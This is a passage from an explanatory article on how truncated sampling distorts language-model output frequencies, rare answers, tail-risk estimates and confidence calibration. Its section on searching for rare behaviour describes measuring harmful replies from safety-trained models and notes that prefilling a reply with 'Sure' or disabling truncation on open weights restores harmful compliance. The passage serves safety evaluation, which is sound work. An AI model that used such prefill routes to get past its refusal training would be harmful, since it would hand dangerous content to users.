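In this formula, T is the maximum length, not the temperature, and p_min is the smallest retained mass that the rule allows at any step. For nucleus sampling, p_min is the threshold p. For top-k, it is k divided by the vocabulary size, which is the mass retained when all tokens are equally likely. At a length of 100 tokens, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 has a limit of 5.1, or a typical factor of about 170 between a text's two frequencies. For top-k with k = 50 and a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens, the limit is 692, or a factor of about 10³⁰⁰. Real models never come near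 the top-k limit, because they never give all tokens equal probability for a hundred steps in a row, but the comparison shows how weak the top-k guarantee is.

### Is the distortion a defect?

Gareev and colleagues tested whether the distortion harms the text by comparing local and global normalisation in Pythia, a family of open models that is now several years old. They used four sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and let each model write up to 512 tokens from an empty prompt. They could not sample from the global distribution directly, so they approximated it. Their program started with an ordinary truncated sample, then repeatedly proposed another and compared the two products of Zs. If the new text had the larger product, the program switched to it. Otherwise, it switched with a probability equal to the new product divided by the current one. After 500 proposals, it kept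 the text it had reached.

Global normalisation did worse than local normalisation in most settings on MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones (higher is better). For the largest model, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 scored 0.51 with local normalisation and 0.11 with global, while top-k sampling at k = 50 scored 0.29 with local and 0.04 with global. The globally normalised texts were also shorter and more repetitive, and several of the published samples are software licence notices or the opening lines of program files.

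Gareev and colleagues offer three explanations:

- Every additional token lowers a text's probability, which favours short texts. Local normalisation partly offsets this by dividing by another Z at each step.
- The texts that a model finds most probable are often dull or repetitive, as the loops in GPT-2's output had already shown.
- A model stuck in a loop is very sure of the next token, so Z is close to 1 throughout and local normalisation gives the loop almost no boost, while texts that pass through uncertain steps gain. Global normalisation puts loops at no such disadvantage.

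They concluded that the distortion may be a useful feature of ordinary truncation. Kempton and Burrell call it a fundamental defect. They prove that, of all distributions over the texts that truncation allows, the truncated sampler's has the largest sum of three quantities. The first is entropy, which measures the variety of the texts. The second is the average log-probability that the model gives them, which Kempton and Burrell use as a stand-in for quality. The third is the average logarithm of the boost, 1/(Z₁ · … · Zₙ), which serves neither aim and pulls the sampler towards texts with many uncertain steps. Global normalisation removes the third quantity. In an experiment with texts of 15 tokens, it produced texts of higher log-probability at any given level of entropy.

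They also measured the distortion in Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. For each sampler, they drew 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts, all beginning with the word "The", and calculated how much the sampler had shifted the odds between the two texts in each pair. To make the comparison fair, they chose settings at which top-k, nucleus sampling and temperature rescaled probabilities by the same amount on average. The table converts the logarithms they reported into factors. In half of the pairs, the odds shifted by at least the factor shown.

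| Matched settings | Top-k | Temperature | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5, T = 0.86, p = 0.65 | 18,000 | 390 | 98 |
| k = 50, T = 0.95, p = 0.88 | 26 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| k = 150, T = 0.98, p = 0.95 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Temperature sampling removes no tokens, but like top-k and nucleus sampling, it rescales probabilities separately at each step. Its distortion is the difference between the resulting distribution over whole texts and the one obtained by raising each whole text's probability to the power 1/T and renormalizing.

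Nucleus sampling distorts the odds least in every row. Its Z always lies between p and 1, so the probabilities of two equally long texts are divided by similar amounts, and much of the effect cancels in the comparison. Top-k sets no minimum for Z, so less of the effect cancels. Some pairs shifted far more than the median. In one pair out of ten, the odds moved by a factor of more than 2,700 at k = 50 and more than 15 at p = 0.88.

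Smaller models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families gave the same ranking. But a text that begins with "The" has many plausible continuations, and Kempton and Burrell expect smaller distortions in models that are more certain of their next token. So the shifts are probably much smaller than those in the table when a recent chat model answers a factual question in a sentence or two.

The two papers reach opposite verdicts, but their results are compatible. Gareev and colleagues compared local and global normalisation at the same k or p, where the global version is less varied. Kempton and Burrell compared them at equal variety, which requires a larger k or p for the global version. Unlike log-probability, MAUVE also penalises a lack of variety. Kempton and Burrell think the biggest reason for the opposite verdicts is length. They fixed the length of every text, while the Pythia texts could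 stop at any point, and for some settings the globally normalised ones were nearly four times shorter. Their measure of quality, log-probability, is also open to dispute, since one explanation for the Pythia results is that the most probable texts are not the best.

The papers' disagreement about quality matters little for measuring confidence. Both show that ordinary truncation changes the odds between whole texts, and those odds don't reflect the model's probabilities any more accurately when the prose is better.

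### How many of the model's texts survive

For a single token, the total variation distance between the sampler and the model was 1 − Z, the probability that the sampler deleted. Whole texts obey the same rule. No surviving text becomes rarer, and every other text has a Q of zero. The total loss is therefore the probability of the texts that fail somewhere, and

distance = 1 − (share of the model's own texts that survive every cut)

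In the cat example, truncation keeps 26% of the model's texts, so the distance is 0.74. The distance is the same under local and global normalisation, because both remove the same texts and neither makes any remaining text less frequent. They differ only in how they divide the removed 0.74 of probability among the remaining texts.

The probability that truncation leaves a text possible falls quickly with the text's length. If the sampler removes 2% of the probability at every step, a text of n tokens sampled from the full distribution has probability 0.98ⁿ of containing only tokens the sampler keeps.

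| Length in tokens | 1% deleted per step | 2% deleted per step | 5% deleted per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |

If truncation removes 2% of the probability at each step, only about 0.2% of the 300-token texts that the model would write under full sampling could still appear. The original argument for truncation used the same arithmetic, since a small chance of sampling a bad token at each step becomes a large chance over a long text.

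Steps differ in how much probability the sampler deletes, although the table treats them as alike. Suppose a 300-token solution has 290 steps at which the sampler deletes 0.1% and ten at which it deletes 5%. Then about 45% of such texts survive (0.999²⁹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰). The surviving share depends mostly on the number of uncertain steps, so when few steps are uncertain, the sampler removes far fewer texts than the length alone would suggest.

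The distance also limits how much the frequency of any answer can change. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 and T = 1, truncation keeps at least 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the probability of three-token texts, so the frequency of a three-token answer can change by at most 14 percentage points. At 300 tokens the limit can be close to 100 points, but the frequency doesn't have to change that much. For example, if a model reaches the answer 42 through thousands of differently worded texts, truncation may remove nearly all of them and leave a few dozen that also end in 42.

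### Texts that never end

The survival argument assumes that every text ends, but the sampler can delete the end-of-text token like any other token. Suppose that after "Yes" a model stops with probability 8% and otherwise continues with a comma and an explanation. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 then never produces the bare answer "Yes".

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, studied the extreme case, in which the sampler deletes the end token at every step. They built a model that always ranks the end token last but gives it at least some fixed minimum probability. Under full sampling, the chance that a text is still running shrinks towards zero, so every text ends. A sampler that deletes even one token per step deletes the end token, so its texts never end. The model gives such endless texts a probability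 of zero. Survival is also zero, so the distance from the model is 1.

Trained models rarely came close to this. Welleck and colleagues had two small recurrent neural networks, an older type of model, continue sentences from Wikipedia, and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.2, 0.06% of one model's continuations and 0.13% of the other's reached that length. With top-k at k = 2, 0.01% did for both models, and with full sampling none did. Always taking the most probable token produced many more, 12% and 1.5%. When they used this method with a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on Wikipedia text, 38% of texts had not ended by the 500-token limit.

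These thresholds are far stricter than the usual 0.9 or 0.95, and non-termination approached zero as k and p increased. In practice, software stops every text at a maximum length, so the main risk when counting answers is that some runs hit the limit before reaching one. Welleck and colleagues proposed adding the end token to the kept set at every step. This guarantees that texts end if the model's own texts do, because rescaling can then only raise the end token's probability. The change does not restore the other deleted tokens, so answer frequencies remain distorted.

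### Different texts, similar accuracy

Khanbayov and Kurban extended their comparison of two truncation rules from one step to whole texts. Each rule keeps only the most probable tokens, so one kept set always lies inside the other, and both samplers can be run together. The program draws a token from the wider set, and if the token is also in the narrower set, both samplers use it. Otherwise the narrower sampler draws again from its own set, and the two texts are generated separately from then on. Until that happens, the probability that both samplers use the same token at a given step is the smaller retained mass divided by the larger.

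In one run on a GSM8K maths problem, a min-p sampler and a nucleus sampler produced the same first eight tokens. At the ninth token, the draw fell between the two cut-offs, and the solutions differed from there on. Both reached the correct answer, 160.

Khanbayov and Kurban call the probability that two samplers diverge at some point within a given length the separation certificate. To compute it, one multiplies the step-by-step ratios along a text, averages the product over many texts that the narrower rule at each step could produce, and subtracts the result from 1. The two samplers cannot differ by more than the certificate on any outcome scored between 0 and 1, such as accuracy or the frequency of a given answer. If the same rule is narrower at every step, the certificate equals the total variation distance between the samplers. This is the case when a truncated sampler is compared with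 full sampling, which deletes nothing, and the certificate is then 1 minus the share of full-sampling texts that survive truncation.

The certificates are large for long answers. Khanbayov and Kurban compared min-p at 0.05 with nucleus sampling at 0.95, both at a temperature of 1. For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the certificate was 0.722 at 256 tokens and 0.945 at 1,024. As a check, they ran the samplers together on 200 problems, and 73% of the pairs of answers had diverged by 256 tokens and 93.5% by 1,024. For a small model trained to write long chains of reasoning, tested on the 30 competition maths problems in AIME 2025, the certificate was 0.9988 at 1,024 tokens and rounded to 1 from 4,096 tokens on.

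Some of the divergence on GSM8K is irrelevant to the answers, because the model kept writing after its solution until it reached the limit. Two settings of the same rule can also be much closer. The certificate for top-k with k = 80 and k = 320 was only 0.174 at 256 tokens. But small certificates are hard to obtain for long texts. For a certificate to guarantee that two samplers differ by at most 10 percentage points over 1,024 tokens, their retained masses would have to agree to within about one part in 10,000 at the average step.

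Accuracy, in contrast, hardly differed. Khanbayov and Kurban tested eight pairs of samplers on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs of up to 256 tokens per problem. Four of the pairs show the range:

| Samplers compared | Certificate | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 80 and k = 320 | 0.174 | 0.0 points | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.98 and p = 0.99 | 0.437 | −0.2 points | −1.4 to 1.0 |
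| Min-p at 0.05 and nucleus at p = 0.95 | 0.710 | 1.7 points | 0.0 to 3.4 |
| Top-k, k = 10, and nucleus at p = 0.70 | 0.992 | −2.3 points | −5.2 to 0.6 |

Across all eight pairs, the measured difference was at most 2.4% of the certificate. In the last row, the two samplers almost always produced different texts, but their accuracy differed by about 2 points, with an interval that allows a gap of up to 5. Accuracy can be similar in such cases because many different texts lead to the same answer, and the grader scores only the answer. All eight pairs come from one small model on one easy test, so the result may not hold for harder questions.

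Truncation can change answer frequencies even when average accuracy stays the same, because opposite changes on different questions can cancel in the average, as with the order of temperature and truncation. Accuracy also doesn't measure how the wrong answers are distributed. If a model's errors are spread over ten different numbers under one sampler and all fall on a single number under another, its accuracy is the same, but under the second sampler it appears to hold one firm misconception.

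The GSM8K data may show such cancellation. Accuracy differed by only 1.3 points between min-p at 0.01 and at 0.30, but in about 20% of the paired runs one sampler was right and the other wrong. These disagreements were split almost equally, with one sampler right in roughly 11% of the pairs and the other in 10%. This doesn't prove that the frequencies on individual questions changed, because two runs of the same sampler also sometimes disagree. With only five runs per problem, the observed share of correct answers can easily be off by 20 points, so detecting a shift of 5 or 10 points on a particular question would take hundreds of runs of each sampler.

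## What happens to rare answers?

If a researcher asks a model the same question 5,000 times and one possible answer never comes up, the replies alone don't show whether the answer is rare or the sampler has made it impossible. More runs would eventually produce a rare answer, but no number of runs will produce one if the sampler deletes a token that every wording of it needs.

### No hits in 5,000 samples

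An answer with a model probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 0.7% chance (0.999^5,000) of never appearing in 5,000 independent samples from the full distribution. With top-k or nucleus sampling, it will never appear if it has only one wording and the first token of that wording is outside the kept set.

| Samples | Chance of missing it under full sampling | Chance of missing it if its first token is outside the kept set | Upper limit on Q after no hits |
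|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 100% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 100% | 0.03% |

The last column comes from a standard calculation. If an answer's frequency is q, the chance that n samples all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nq) when q is small. This falls to 5% when nq is about 3. If n samples all miss the answer, a researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that its frequency is at most about 3/n.

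With a truncated sampler, the calculation limits only the answer's sampled frequency, Q, and not its model probability, P. For example, if a model gives one token 91% and another 9%, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 never produces the second. After 5,000 runs, a researcher correctly concludes that the second token's sampled frequency is below 0.06%, but its model probability of 9% is 150 times that limit.

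Someone who knows the sampler's settings can put a loose upper limit on P for an answer that never appears in the samples. At p = 0.9 and T = 1, the deleted tokens together have at most 10% of the probability, so a one-token answer with more than 10% is never deleted. About 30 samples that don't contain the answer are enough to rule out a probability that high, and a million more would not lower the limit. With top-k at k = 50, at least 50 tokens are at least as probable as any deleted one, so a deleted token has a probability of at most 1/51, or about 2%. An answer with many wordings can lose more than that, because the sampler may delete several of them.

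A low temperature makes rare answers rarer without making them impossible. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them with probability 1 in 1,000 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces that probability to about 1 in 19,000. The chance that the answer never appears in 5,000 samples rises from 0.7% to 77%, but taking more samples can still reveal it.

Even full sampling needs many runs to find some outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives a probability of about 1 in 16,000 that GPT-2 Small uses the word "Sorceress" when continuing "Once upon a time" for 50 tokens. With 5,000 full samples, we would miss the word 74% of the time, and we would need about 49,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

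### Which rare answers survive

Truncation can remove one answer and keep another even when the model gives both the same probability. Suppose each has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The removed answer might begin with a token that has a probability of 0.1%, with the remaining tokens almost certain, while the kept answer consists of three tokens with a probability of 10% each.

Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 removes at most 5% of the probability at any step, so it always keeps a token with 10% probability. The second answer therefore remains possible, and dividing by Z at each step raises its frequency to as much as 0.117%. The first answer remains possible only if the tokens ranked above its opening token have a total probability below 95%, so a single alternative with 96% would eliminate it.

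So whether a text can appear depends on its least likely tokens rather than its overall probability. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 never rules out a text of ten tokens with 6% probability each, even though the whole text has a probability of about 6 in 10 trillion. The same sampler can rule out a one-token answer with a probability of 4%.

Top-k sampling can raise the frequency of a surviving rare answer much further. Suppose the 50 most probable tokens hold half of the probability at each of the second answer's three steps. Sampling with k = 50 then doubles the probability of each of the answer's tokens, which raises the answer's frequency from 0.1% to 0.8%. In 5,000 runs, it would appear about 40 times instead of 5. A researcher who saw only these runs would think the answer much more common than the model's probabilities imply.

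Most answers can be worded in several ways, and a rare answer disappears only if the sampler removes all of them. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1%. Half of that comes from replies that open with "No", an unlikely first word, and half from replies that open with a common word such as "It" and disagree later. If truncation removes the first group and keeps the second, the answer appears in slightly more than 0.05% of runs.

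Some strange outputs may also survive truncation because most of their tokens are likely. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) examined rare completions from a small model trained on children's stories, selecting those with extreme readability scores. Many were highly repetitive, and one included a friend named "Trurururu". Truncation would do little to stop such loops, because the model usually assigns a very high probability to the next token in them.

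### How often truncation removes a writer's word

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often truncation would rule out a word that a person had written. They ran language models over human text and checked at every position whether the writer's next token was in the kept set. The exclusion rate is the share of tokens outside that set. They wanted to explain why software can detect machine-generated text, but the exclusion rate also shows how much ordinary language a sampler can't produce.

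They used 5,261 English texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news reports, and five open models: GPT2-XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B. The table gives the average exclusion rates over the five models.

| Setting | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 5.4% | 4.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
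| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 7.4% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.99 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The model usually ranked the writer's token first or second, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because a minority of tokens ranked very low. If exclusions were independent, excluding 3.9% of tokens would leave about 45% of 20-token sentences possible, and excluding 8% would leave about 19%. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions may not be independent, so these percentages are rough.

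In a second analysis of the same models, top-k sampling with k = 10 deleted 18% of the probability on average and excluded 18.8% of writers' tokens, while nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 deleted 8% and excluded 8.8%. People therefore chose words from the deleted tail about as often as the models' probabilities implied. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that this match, which is averaged over many positions, doesn't prove that the models' individual probabilities are accurate.

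In a separate test with three GPT-2 models, truncation removed tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, much more often than tokens in function words, such as "the" and "of". With k = 10, the kept set excluded 42.4% of tokens in content words but only 12.0% of those in function words. With k = 50, the rates were 24.4% and 2.7%. Answers usually differ in a content word, such as a name, so truncation may remove them more often than the overall rates suggest.

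The five models in the table are base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the texts were prose rather than replies to questions. Top-k and nucleus sampling may exclude far less when a chat model is nearly certain of a short factual answer. The rates for fiction and Wikipedia may also be too low, because the models probably saw many of those texts in training.

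Epsilon sampling deletes every token whose probability is below a fixed floor. With a floor of 0.03%, it excluded 4.2% of the writers' tokens and kept an average of 91 candidates per step, while nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 excluded 8.8% and kept 86. The floor also makes a zero count more informative about P. If a one-token answer never appears in 10,000 runs at T = 1, either the sampler deleted it, so P is below 0.03%, or the sampler kept it, and the 3/n rule gives the same upper limit.

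### Model probabilities of rare texts

Full sampling makes every rare text possible again, at the probability the model assigns it, but that probability may be a poor estimate of how common the text is in real language. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) tested this with an artificial language. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million English sentences and treated its output as a language, which let them calculate the exact probability of any sentence in it. They trained new models on a million sentences from this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 sentences that those models hadn't seen.

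The new models gave these sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimates but didn't remove them. To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues corrupted the test sentences with up to 30 random edits, such as swapping two tokens or inserting one. The model they tested gave the heavily corrupted sentences too much probability.

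This agrees with the view that a model's tail mixes real possibilities with noise, which was the original argument for removing it. The experiment used small models from several years ago, and its artificial language was probably less structured than English, so the size of the error may not apply to current models. But the experiment distinguishes the probability a model gives a rare answer from the answer's true probability. Under full sampling, the answer's frequency measures the model's probability, even if that probability is inaccurate.

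### Searching for rare behaviour

Safety researchers often want to know whether a model ever produces a dangerous reply. A company whose chatbot answers a million requests a day can expect an average of one such reply a day even if the chance per request is one in a million. Studies of rare outputs have used very different sampling settings, partly because they address different questions.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, none worded to get around the training. For each request, they generated one greedy reply (top-k with k = 1) and 10,000 replies at a temperature of 1. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful.

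| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding returns the same text each time, so repeating the run 10,000 times would not have revealed the behaviour in the last column.

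Because 10,000 replies per request are expensive, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to create a version that gives harmful replies more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the change:

estimate = average of (P(text) / R(text)) × h(text)

Here R is the probability that the altered version gives the text, and h is 1 for a harmful text and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sampled texts are harmful, and each is 200 times less likely under the original model than under the altered version. The estimate is 20/200 divided by 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to get matching results.

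The method requires R to be positive for every text that the original model can produce. If the altered version were truncated, some harmful texts could never be sampled, and the estimate would usually be too low, however many samples were drawn. Angell and colleagues avoid this by mixing some of the original model's distribution into the altered one. Even so, an estimate of zero can be misleading. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly 0, but for a paraphrase it was 14%.

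In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a harmful output for each request in a small test set, then used the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. The prediction relies on a pattern in how P, the highest probability among n requests, grows with n: −log(−log P) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

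In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a fixed harmful sentence directly from the model, which takes little compute and no sampling. This method misses replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 replies per request and counted those that contained a key term.

Other studies remove chance from the output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set the temperature to 0 and drew the inputs at random. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice, for tokens where this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. A temperature of 0 makes the output a fixed function of the input, so the result measures how rare the triggering inputs are, not P. If a model gave a harmful token a probability of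 30% on every input but always ranked a refusal higher, the measured probability would be zero. Wu and Hilton call the combination of single-token outputs and zero temperature unrealistic.

Two papers from 2026 continue this approach. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also counts only the top token. Parulekar and Liu found that methods which search for triggering inputs often find none and report a probability of zero, so they designed a scoring rule that can still compare such estimates with better ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses greedy decoding to estimate how often artificial prompts cause extremely long or repetitive replies in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It presents the results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates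 of how often such replies occur in everyday use.

### The model and the deployed system

A company may care only about its own chatbot, which uses a fixed sampler. If the chatbot gives no harmful reply to a request in 100,000 runs, the company can say with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful replies to that request is below 0.003%. Truncation doesn't weaken this conclusion, because users receive truncated samples too. But it doesn't extend to the same model under other sampler settings.

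Suppose a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 98% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time, and complies in 90% of the replies that begin with "Sure". It then complies by this route 0.9% of the time, so 5,000 samples drawn without truncation would contain about 45 such replies. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 removes "Sure" as an opening, so a company that tests the model this way would find none. But if the model's weights are public, anyone can turn truncation off and restore the 0.9% rate. Some services also let users write the first words of the model's reply, and a user who supplies "Sure" would get a harmful answer about 90% of the time.

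Truncation can also make a deployed system more dangerous than it appears under full sampling. A harmful text becomes more frequent if truncation keeps all of its tokens, and nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 can make a 20-token text up to 2.8 times as frequent. Tests of the deployed system should therefore use its actual settings, while tests of the model itself should use full sampling.

With importance sampling, a researcher who has the model's token probabilities can use one set of texts to estimate both the model's rate of harmful replies and the deployed system's rate. The formula uses each text's P for the first estimate and its Q under the deployed system's sampler for the second. In the "Sure" example, the first estimate would be about 0.9% and the second would be zero.

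## How far do measured confidence scores move?

Most studies of confidence ask a model each question repeatedly and reduce its answers to one number. Truncation changes that number because it changes the answer frequencies used to calculate it. With a nucleus threshold of 0.9, answers that are right 92% of the time can get a confidence score of 100%. In a direct comparison from 2026, however, truncation changed the scores only a little, partly because ten replies per question are too few to show the change clearly.

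### Two scores from one set of answers

The simplest confidence score is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Using the most common answer as the final answer is called self-consistency.

Semantic entropy also takes the smaller groups into account. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compute it in three steps. They sample several replies, group the ones that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Two replies belong to the same group if each implies the other. If s is a group's share, then

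semantic entropy = −Σ s · ln(s), summed over the groups

The result is 0 when all replies fall into one group and 1.39 when they are spread evenly over four, so a higher value means more uncertainty. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use entropy-based scores like this to detect "confabulations", which they define as arbitrary and incorrect answers.

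Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and a single token decides its answer. It gives Canberra a probability of 0.72, Sydney 0.19, Melbourne 0.06 and Perth 0.03. The table shows the long-run values of both scores, with Canberra's share as the majority share.

| Sampler | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Semantic entropy | Chance that ten replies all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
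| Full sampling | 72% | 19% | 6% | 3% | 0.83 | 4% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0% | 0.71 | 5% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 79% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0.51 | 10% |
| T = 0.6 and p = 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.32 | 36% |

At p = 0.9, the majority share rises by 7 points, or about a tenth of its value, while the entropy falls by 38%. Entropy changes more because small groups contribute a lot to it. Melbourne and Perth have 9% of the probability but account for a third of the entropy under full sampling. Adding a temperature of 0.6 lowers the entropy by a further 0.19, and in this example applying the temperature before or after the nucleus cutoff makes no difference.

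Truncation usually makes a model look more confident, but it can make the model look less confident when an answer has many wordings. In the earlier example of an answer with twelve wordings, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 lowers the majority share from 60% to 56% and raises the semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.69.

A program can calculate a group's share by counting replies or, as *Semantic Uncertainty* does, by adding up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each group. If it adds up the model's probabilities from before the cut, the frequencies of the surviving texts no longer distort the score, which helps with long replies. But a group that the sampler has deleted still contributes nothing. In the Canberra example, both methods give 79% and 21% at p = 0.9.

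Small samples also distort confidence scores. With ten replies drawn by full sampling, the entropy in the Canberra example would average about 0.67 instead of its long-run value of 0.83, because ten replies often miss Melbourne or Perth. That average is lower than the long-run value with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95. With ten replies at p = 0.9, the average would be about 0.46. Small samples also inflate the majority share. If a model is split evenly between two answers, the more common answer in a set of ten replies has a 62% share on average. Both biases shrink as the number of replies grows.

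### What truncation does to calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Among all the questions with a score of 0.8, the model should answer 80% correctly:

P(answer is right | score = s) = s, for every s

*Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that covers all possible answers. For example, among all the questions for which a model gives option A 60%, option B 30% and option C 10%, the right answer must be A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

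The table shows the effect of truncation alone on a hypothetical model that is perfectly calibrated under full sampling. Each question has two possible answers, each one token long. The first column gives the model's probability for its more likely answer, which is also how often that answer is right.

| Answers that are right | Score under full sampling | Score at p = 0.9 | Score at T = 0.6, then p = 0.9 |
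|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 66% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

A plot of accuracy against score would be a straight diagonal under full sampling. With nucleus sampling alone, the curve would leave the diagonal only where the score jumps to certainty. Applying a temperature of 0.6 first makes the distortion much worse, because the jump happens at a lower accuracy and the scores below it rise too.

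Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the questions into bins by score, measure the difference between accuracy and average score in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of questions:

ECE = Σ (questions in bin / all questions) · |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

The ECE is an average, so it can be small even when one part of the range is heavily distorted. Suppose the imaginary model's probabilities for its preferred answers are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 affects only the top fifth of the questions, and their scores are 5 points too high on average, so the ECE is 1 point. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.6 while keeping p = 0.9 raises the ECE to about 9 points.

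The Brier score, another common measure, is even less sensitive to the jump. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 92% of answers are right, a confidence score of 0.92 gives a Brier score of 0.074, and a confidence score of 1 gives 0.08. A logarithmic penalty would differ far more, since a single wrong answer with a confidence score of 1 makes it infinite. Readers of a study that reports only ECE and Brier scores can therefore miss that many of its "certain" answers were doubtful according to the model's own probabilities.

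Real models are not perfectly calibrated, and truncation can make them look better calibrated. Suppose a model gives its answers a probability of 92% but is right 99% of the time. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 raises the frequency of those answers to 100%, which reduces the gap from 7 points to 1. A lower ECE after truncation therefore doesn't mean that the frequencies have moved closer to the model's own probabilities.

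Researchers can also correct the scores afterwards by comparing them with known answers. Tomov and colleagues asked each question 20 times, computed the share of each answer, and fitted a function that turns these shares into better probabilities. On questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU that were not used to fit the function, choosing answers from the corrected probabilities raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B from 80% to 90%.

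Such a correction can fix the average error that truncation causes, but it can't restore the information that truncation removes. Suppose a calibrated model gives its answer a probability of 92% on half of a test's questions and 99.9% on the other half. At p = 0.9, every question gets a score of 100%. The best possible correction changes every score to 96%, which is too high for the first half and too low for the second. Tomov and colleagues make the same distinction mathematically, dividing the total error into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that it can't.

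### Using scores to rank questions

Many applications only need answers ranked by confidence, without exact probabilities. For example, a hospital might want doctors to check the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers. Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A model that is right on 70% of questions would be calibrated if it gave every answer a score of 0.7, but the scores couldn't be used to find the errors. Tomov and colleagues argue that calibration improves decisions on average but does not help with selective prediction, in which a system declines to answer the questions it is least sure about.

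Researchers often use the AUROC to measure how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

For questions with two one-token answers, nucleus sampling never reverses the order of the scores, but it creates ties. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, giving its preferred answer a probability of 60% on 100 of them, 80% on another 100, 92% on 400 and 99% on 400. Under full sampling with very many runs, the AUROC is 0.81. At p = 0.9, the questions at 92% and 99% all get a score of 100%, and the AUROC drops to 0.75. The score still identifies the 200 most doubtful questions, but it can't be used to choose which of the other 800 to check next, and those contain 36 of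 the 96 errors.

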